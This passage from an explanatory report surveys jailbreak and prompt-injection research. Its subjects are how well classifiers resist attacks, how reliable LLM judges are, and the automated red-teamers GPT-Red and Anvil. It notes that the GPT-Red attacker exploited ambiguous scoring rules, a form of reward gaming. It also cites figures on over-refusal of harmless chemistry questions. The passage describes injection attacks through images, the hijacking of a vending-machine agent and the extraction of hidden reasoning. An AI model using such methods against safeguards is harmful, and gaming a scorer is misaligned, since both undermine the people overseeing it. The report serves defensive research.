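The compute savings are credible. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

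The robustness ranking is less certain. If the exchange classifier were no harder to break than the old system, a gap at least this large in its favor would still appear about one time in four. The guarded models also differed, as did some of the questions and bounties. In the final test, about 1,736 hours of paid human effort produced one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

Paid participants may not be the strongest attackers, though. With a lot of effort and some automated tools, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method that had broken Constitutional Classifiers, and said it believed this was the first automated attack to do so. The only feedback the method needs is whether the system blocks an input.

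These defenses seem to make attacks harder. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the same institute, reports that every system the institute had tested could be broken, but that the time needed to break some of them had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

### The cost of false refusals

Anthropic describes the new refusal rate, 0.05%, as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but this overstates the improvement. The older figure was the increase over an unguarded model's refusal rate, measured on a small sample with a different constitution. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and tested it on production traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Adding the probe raised refusals slightly compared with using only the two classifiers in sequence.

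These rates are all low, but at 0.05%, a service with 10 million conversations a day would refuse 5,000 of them, and at 0.38% it would refuse 38,000. Some of those would be real attacks, but the harmless ones are not spread evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. An average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry or biology, is therefore a poor guide to how often a working chemist's harmless questions will be refused.

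### How often the judge is wrong

A classifier's false alarm annoys a user. A judge's false alarm becomes a finding in a paper.

Before running PAIR, Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges. Three experts labeled 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks, and the team took the majority vote as correct. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 88% of the time. It flagged 16% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks (false positives) and missed 7% of those that were (false negatives). Llama Guard agreed 76% of the time, with 7% false positives and 47% false negatives. The team chose Llama Guard because they thought it worse to count a harmless reply as a jailbreak than to miss a real one, and because anyone can download it and repeat the experiment.

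In an automated search these two errors have very different effects. If the judge misses a jailbreak, the search carries on and may find another. If it flags a harmless reply, the search stops and records a success. For a false-positive rate $f$ and $n$ harmless replies, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

assuming the errors are independent. With $f = 0.07$ and PAIR's maximum of 90 queries, that comes to more than 99%. PAIR should have appeared to jailbreak almost any model on almost any request.

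PAIR failed on all 100 requests against Claude 2, using up to 90 queries for each. The judge therefore flagged none of about 9,000 replies, whereas a 7% false-positive rate would have produced about 630 flags. The 7% estimate is rough because it comes from only about 50 replies, but even a 1% rate would have produced about 90 flags. Probably, Claude 2 mostly gave flat refusals, which are easy to classify, while the labeled set included more replies that were hard to classify. A judge's error rate on one set of replies may not hold on another.

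*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a study from March 2026, tested four judges on replies that five attack methods had drawn from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The study also examined an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies to slightly altered versions of a request, which creates many chances for a judge to mark a harmless reply as harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for these false positives and the lowest afterward.

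The coin-flip result covers only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. To save labor, people labeled only those 6,642 replies, and they rated just 1,437 of them as harmful. This selection excluded most ordinary refusals, which any judge gets right, so the result doesn't measure how accurate judges are across all replies. It does show that judges are close to useless at checking one another's positives, which are what attack papers report.

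Unlike these experiments, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language-model judges under deliberate attack. It evaluated 15 techniques for manipulating their verdicts and 8 defenses, and many of the techniques worked consistently across tasks and models.

### Rubrics, several judges and human checks

One response is to give the judge a more structured task. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. The best, JADES, splits the forbidden question into weighted parts and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. A judge that gave a single overall verdict did much worse. It matched 85.5% of the labels in the second set, but that set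 had so few successful jailbreaks that answering "failed" every time would have scored 78%. More than a third of the successes it reported there were false.

JADES's developers also built the first of these sets, which may have helped it, but it led on the second as well. Mu found that the classifier from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, agreed with people 88.3% of the time on the first set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's replies to plain harmful requests, so neither figure should be quoted as its general accuracy.

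Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organization FAR.AI instead asked one model separately whether the reply complied, whether it stayed on the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three tests. The method's verdicts matched 89.0% of 600 human labels. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks as jailbreaks, but it missed 23.6% of the real ones.

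Accepting some missed jailbreaks is sensible for anyone who wants to avoid false alarms, but it weakens a finding that no jailbreak is universal. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the questions in a field. In biology, their judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology question would be counted as succeeding on about 67% of them and wouldn't qualify as universal.

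Human review, even of a sample of cases, remains the best way to find out whether a judge overcounts or undercounts successful attacks. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, had people review 18% of its final cases, half of which the judge had marked as successes and half as failures. The reviewers agreed with the judge 98% of the time, and every disagreement was an attack that the judge had wrongly counted as a success. Unlike reviewers in most jailbreak studies, they could check the record of the agent's actions to see whether an attack had taken effect.

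## GPT-Red and Anvil: AI red-teamers at OpenAI and Anthropic

People can check a judge's verdicts by reading a sample of them, but to check a defense, somebody has to seriously try to break it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defenses with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero. On a selected subset of the tests, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

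The human figure pools the work of more than 500 competition participants, so it doesn't mean a typical participant beat the search.

One of the 12 was Meta SecAlign, the prompt-injection defense that the *Claudini* agents later broke by other means. It had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the automated search succeeded 96% of the time. Milad Nasr and colleagues point out that the same thing happened years ago with image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures gave little protection, but it helped to keep generating new attacks against the model as it learned. Nasr, who ran the paper's reinforcement-learning attack, also coauthored a project that applies this approach to OpenAI's main models.

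### How GPT-Red learns to attack

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained mainly to write prompt injections. Its training started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that this training took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which would make it the largest documented safety training run.

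The method is self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train at the same time. One round goes as follows:

1. The training system picks a task for a defender, such as searching the web or editing code, and a place where an outsider could plausibly tamper with it, such as one search result or one email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send (simulated) private data elsewhere.
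2. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks look for rule-breaking. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
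6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The second half of the defender's reward is important because a defender that only had to block attacks could score perfectly by refusing to read email. For simpler tasks, such as never revealing a PIN, a program determines the winner, and one side's gain is often the other's loss. In jailbreak training, a rubric scores how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it.

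The validity checks keep the attacker from cheating, for example by rewriting parts of the defender's tools that no outsider could reach. Programs and language models check that the attack stays within the rules, including any limits on format and length. In jailbreak training, they also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have, and requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or another superficial change.

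Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective based on qualitative inspection, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. Attackers in their experiments did learn to exploit ambiguous rules. In one example, the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program would count as breaking a ban on symbols, so the attacker would get credit for a harmless reply.

### Why GPT-Red trains against several defenders

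Early versions of GPT-Red trained against a single defender and often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, the same problem that produced the many questions about invisibility in 2022. To address this, the team trained it against many defenders, especially ones that were very good at resisting different kinds of attack. No single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its particular weakness.

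To check this, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring its attacks to each defender. The test doesn't measure how much the attacks on any one defender varied, so the team judged that by reading GPT-Red's attacks, which they found very diverse even within the same exercise.

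Letting the defender keep learning also seems to help. When only the attacker was trained, it got better at breaking the defender it trained against but did worse against unfamiliar ones and was more likely to repeat itself. Tava's small experiment suggested the same.

Training against an attacker that was also learning helped defenders too. In a controlled comparison with a smaller GPT-5 model, the defender trained this way improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Defenders that faced an attacker with fixed weights did worse, even when that attacker could test and revise its drafts.

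Testing drafts is useful in itself. PAIR favored many short conversations, but GPT-Red found the opposite with a much newer attacker model. For the same number of queries, revising one attack repeatedly worked better than making independent attempts, most clearly when the attacker had many queries. The attacker can also write and run code that produces attacks. But it often sees the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, and sometimes a full record of what the defender did, which is more than most outside attackers would get.

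### Attacks inside pictures

Unlike PAIR and TAP, GPT-Red can also attack through images. In these exercises, it has access to OpenAI's image generator, Images 2.0, and must submit a finished picture. It can change the picture's layout or wording and try again before submitting.

Some defenders operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Against these, the attacker controls one region of a web page, such as a banner advertisement or a comment. Other defenders search the web or retrieve documents, and the attacker adds a picture to the results or replaces one. A replacement has to keep the facts the defender needs, since otherwise the defender would fail its task for reasons unrelated to security. In one example, GPT-Red made a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included a web address for collecting stolen data.

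This is the clearest case so far of a large multimodal model used as an attack tool in the sense of the 2024 workshop, but it is a small part of the project. GPT-Red's results are mostly evidence about text-based prompt injection, because it had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

### GPT-Red compared with people

For the main comparison, OpenAI used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people tried to plant instructions in material that AI agents would read. OpenAI replaced the human-written attacks with model-written ones and ran them against GPT-5.1.

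GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red substantially outperformed the people, and it also beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of test queries. GPT-Red's lead over the people therefore came partly from testing drafts and partly from its special training.

Together with the 2025 result, this does not show that machines overtook the best human attackers in nine months. Nasr and colleagues counted what a large group of people achieved collectively, while the GPT-Red comparison uses average success rates. The competition's scenarios also had a preset goal and place to attack. Wallace and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not try.

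OpenAI also tested GPT-Red in two less familiar settings. The first was a set of ten exercises about stealing data from a coding agent, with three runs per attacker. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy exercises but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress. In the second, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. GPT-Red was well prepared for this attack, since it had a description of the system and a simulation to practice on.

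### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had been using weaker precursors since GPT-5.2. In a held-out exercise based on the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate fell steadily across the models tested, starting with GPT-5.3, and was under 4% against GPT-5.6.

On other held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 succeeded between just over 50% and 89% of the time. The team deliberately made these tests hard by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and testing it on the stronger half, and by excluding all agentic coding from its training. Errors in the labels and rewards also made a perfect score impossible on some tests. Even so, GPT-5.6 failed almost half the time on its worst test, so it is still far from secure.

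Resistance to one family of attacks that GPT-Red had discovered rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training and then served as the tester, so the figure of under 4% may partly reflect resistance to GPT-Red's attacks in particular. An equally strong attacker that had played no part in the training would be a better test. The figure is also an average over attempts, and real attackers can try again. At 4% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. Repeated attempts on one target aren't independent, so the true chance could be much lower. The test also left out the additional protections in OpenAI's products, which makes the risk look higher than it would be in use.

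GPT-5.6 did even better against attacks that people had written for the competition, resisting all of them once the researchers had corrected one grading error. But these were old attacks that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6. Several of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks.

### Anvil

In February 2026, Anthropic set a similar goal of building, by January 2027, a method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed all of its bug bounty participants combined. The goal covered classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's archive page *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which the page doesn't name.

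In November, Anthropic introduced the system as Anvil. One of the lead authors is Chawin Sitawarin, who had run the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarized the announcement in detail in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

Anvil is closer to that search than to GPT-Red. It relies mainly on Claude's existing abilities and runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, each probing a model with its safety classifiers switched on. Researchers can suggest initial strategies, and each session adjusts its next request after each reply from the target. Anvil also has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which outside attackers normally can't see.

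AI red-teamers are meant to find problems quickly, because a developer may have only hours or days to test a model's safeguards before release, while attackers can spend weeks or months on it afterward.

The table compares Anvil with people in three fields, using the figures from 智东西.

| Field | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: 8 questions, 3 generations of classifier | Best submissions from bug bounties lasting weeks to months | More severe jailbreaks in 23 of 24 pairings and a tie in the other, within 24 to 48 hours |
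| Cybersecurity: 6 tasks, 4 guarded model set-ups | 11 successes reported in 22 pairings tried, of which Anthropic accepted 2 | Success in all 24 pairings, with the first break taking 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Hidden reasoning: first substantial leak | About 102,200 requests | 435 requests |

The biology result is the best documented, since Anthropic's page gives the same figures. In one of the bounties, people worked 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. The fairer comparison with Anvil is two days against seven weeks, because Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time with many sessions running at once, while the 430 hours are total human effort. That is still a big difference to a company about to release a model. Anthropic set the target, ran the contest and judged the outcome itself.

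The human experts reported 11 successes in the cybersecurity test, but in nine of them a less guarded or unguarded model had helped to write or run the attack code. Anthropic excluded these nine because it required the guarded model to carry out every step. That is a sensible way to test one model's safeguards, but a criminal could also use other models, so the experts' own count may better reflect what people could achieve in practice.

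Anvil also clearly outperformed Anthropic's previous automated red-teamer. With a similar budget, it completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for the older system. The safeguards did slow Anvil down. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with them off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold.

Hidden reasoning is the text that a model writes before its answer and that the company keeps from users. The figure of 435 requests covers only the first success, which can depend heavily on luck. The number of successful tasks is a more reliable comparison. By the time Anvil had sent about as many requests as the people needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks each side found were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and coverage.

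### What people found that Anvil missed

Anthropic also compared the kinds of attack that Anvil and people used in the biology tests. Claude read samples of the records from both and sorted the attacks into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of them, people alone used 18, and Anvil alone used 6.

People therefore used more strategies than Anvil, 48 to 36. But Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. The strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people used.

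It still has value, because an attack that is weak today might become strong after a classifier changes, and a company that relied only on Anvil would have missed a third of the known strategies. The count is rough because it depends on samples and on how finely Claude distinguished between strategies.

### Using Anvil to improve the safeguards

Anthropic used Anvil to compare successive versions of the classifiers that stop models from revealing their hidden reasoning. The researchers assembled 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. These sessions cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order.

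The measure was the number of requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. Updating the classifiers from an early version to the current one roughly tripled this number, from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1.

The classifiers looked much better in a test with fixed attacks, where the share that slipped past them fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, nearly an 80-fold improvement. That result alone would have been misleading, because an adaptive attacker could still get through with a few thousand more requests.

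In real traffic, the success rate of attacks to extract hidden reasoning also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other improvements during the same period and doesn't attribute the whole drop to Anvil, but the drop suggests that Anvil's tests are relevant to real attacks.

A tool like Anvil could also help attackers. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards of the Claude model doing the attacking, the safeguards stopped 97% of the red-teaming sessions, mostly at the first request. Anyone copying Anvil with an ordinary Claude account would have to get past those safeguards. They could use a different model, but Anvil generally did better with stronger versions of Claude, so a weaker model would probably make the copy less effective.

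### Handing over the repairs

Anvil can find a weakness and show which version of a classifier resists it best. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) proposes that an agent could also make the repairs. Anthropic's existing A3 system writes training examples to fix a safety problem and fine-tunes a model on them, but it works within a predefined pipeline. Skye and Eam wanted the agent to design its own interventions.

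The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a version of Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, that had been altered to remove its refusals. The GPT agent had 12 hours to make the model safe again while keeping it useful. It wrote examples of good behavior, trained the model on them, checked the result on 338 questions and tried again. Each attempt started from the altered model, so the agent had to learn from its earlier experiments and couldn't just train for longer. The researchers held back another 337 questions until the agent had chosen a final version.

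Holding those questions back makes it harder for the agent to succeed by tailoring its fix to the test. But both sets of questions came from existing collections, and another model graded the answers. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can restore ordinary refusals. Testing whether the repaired model would withstand a determined attacker would require attacking it with a system like GPT-Red or Anvil.
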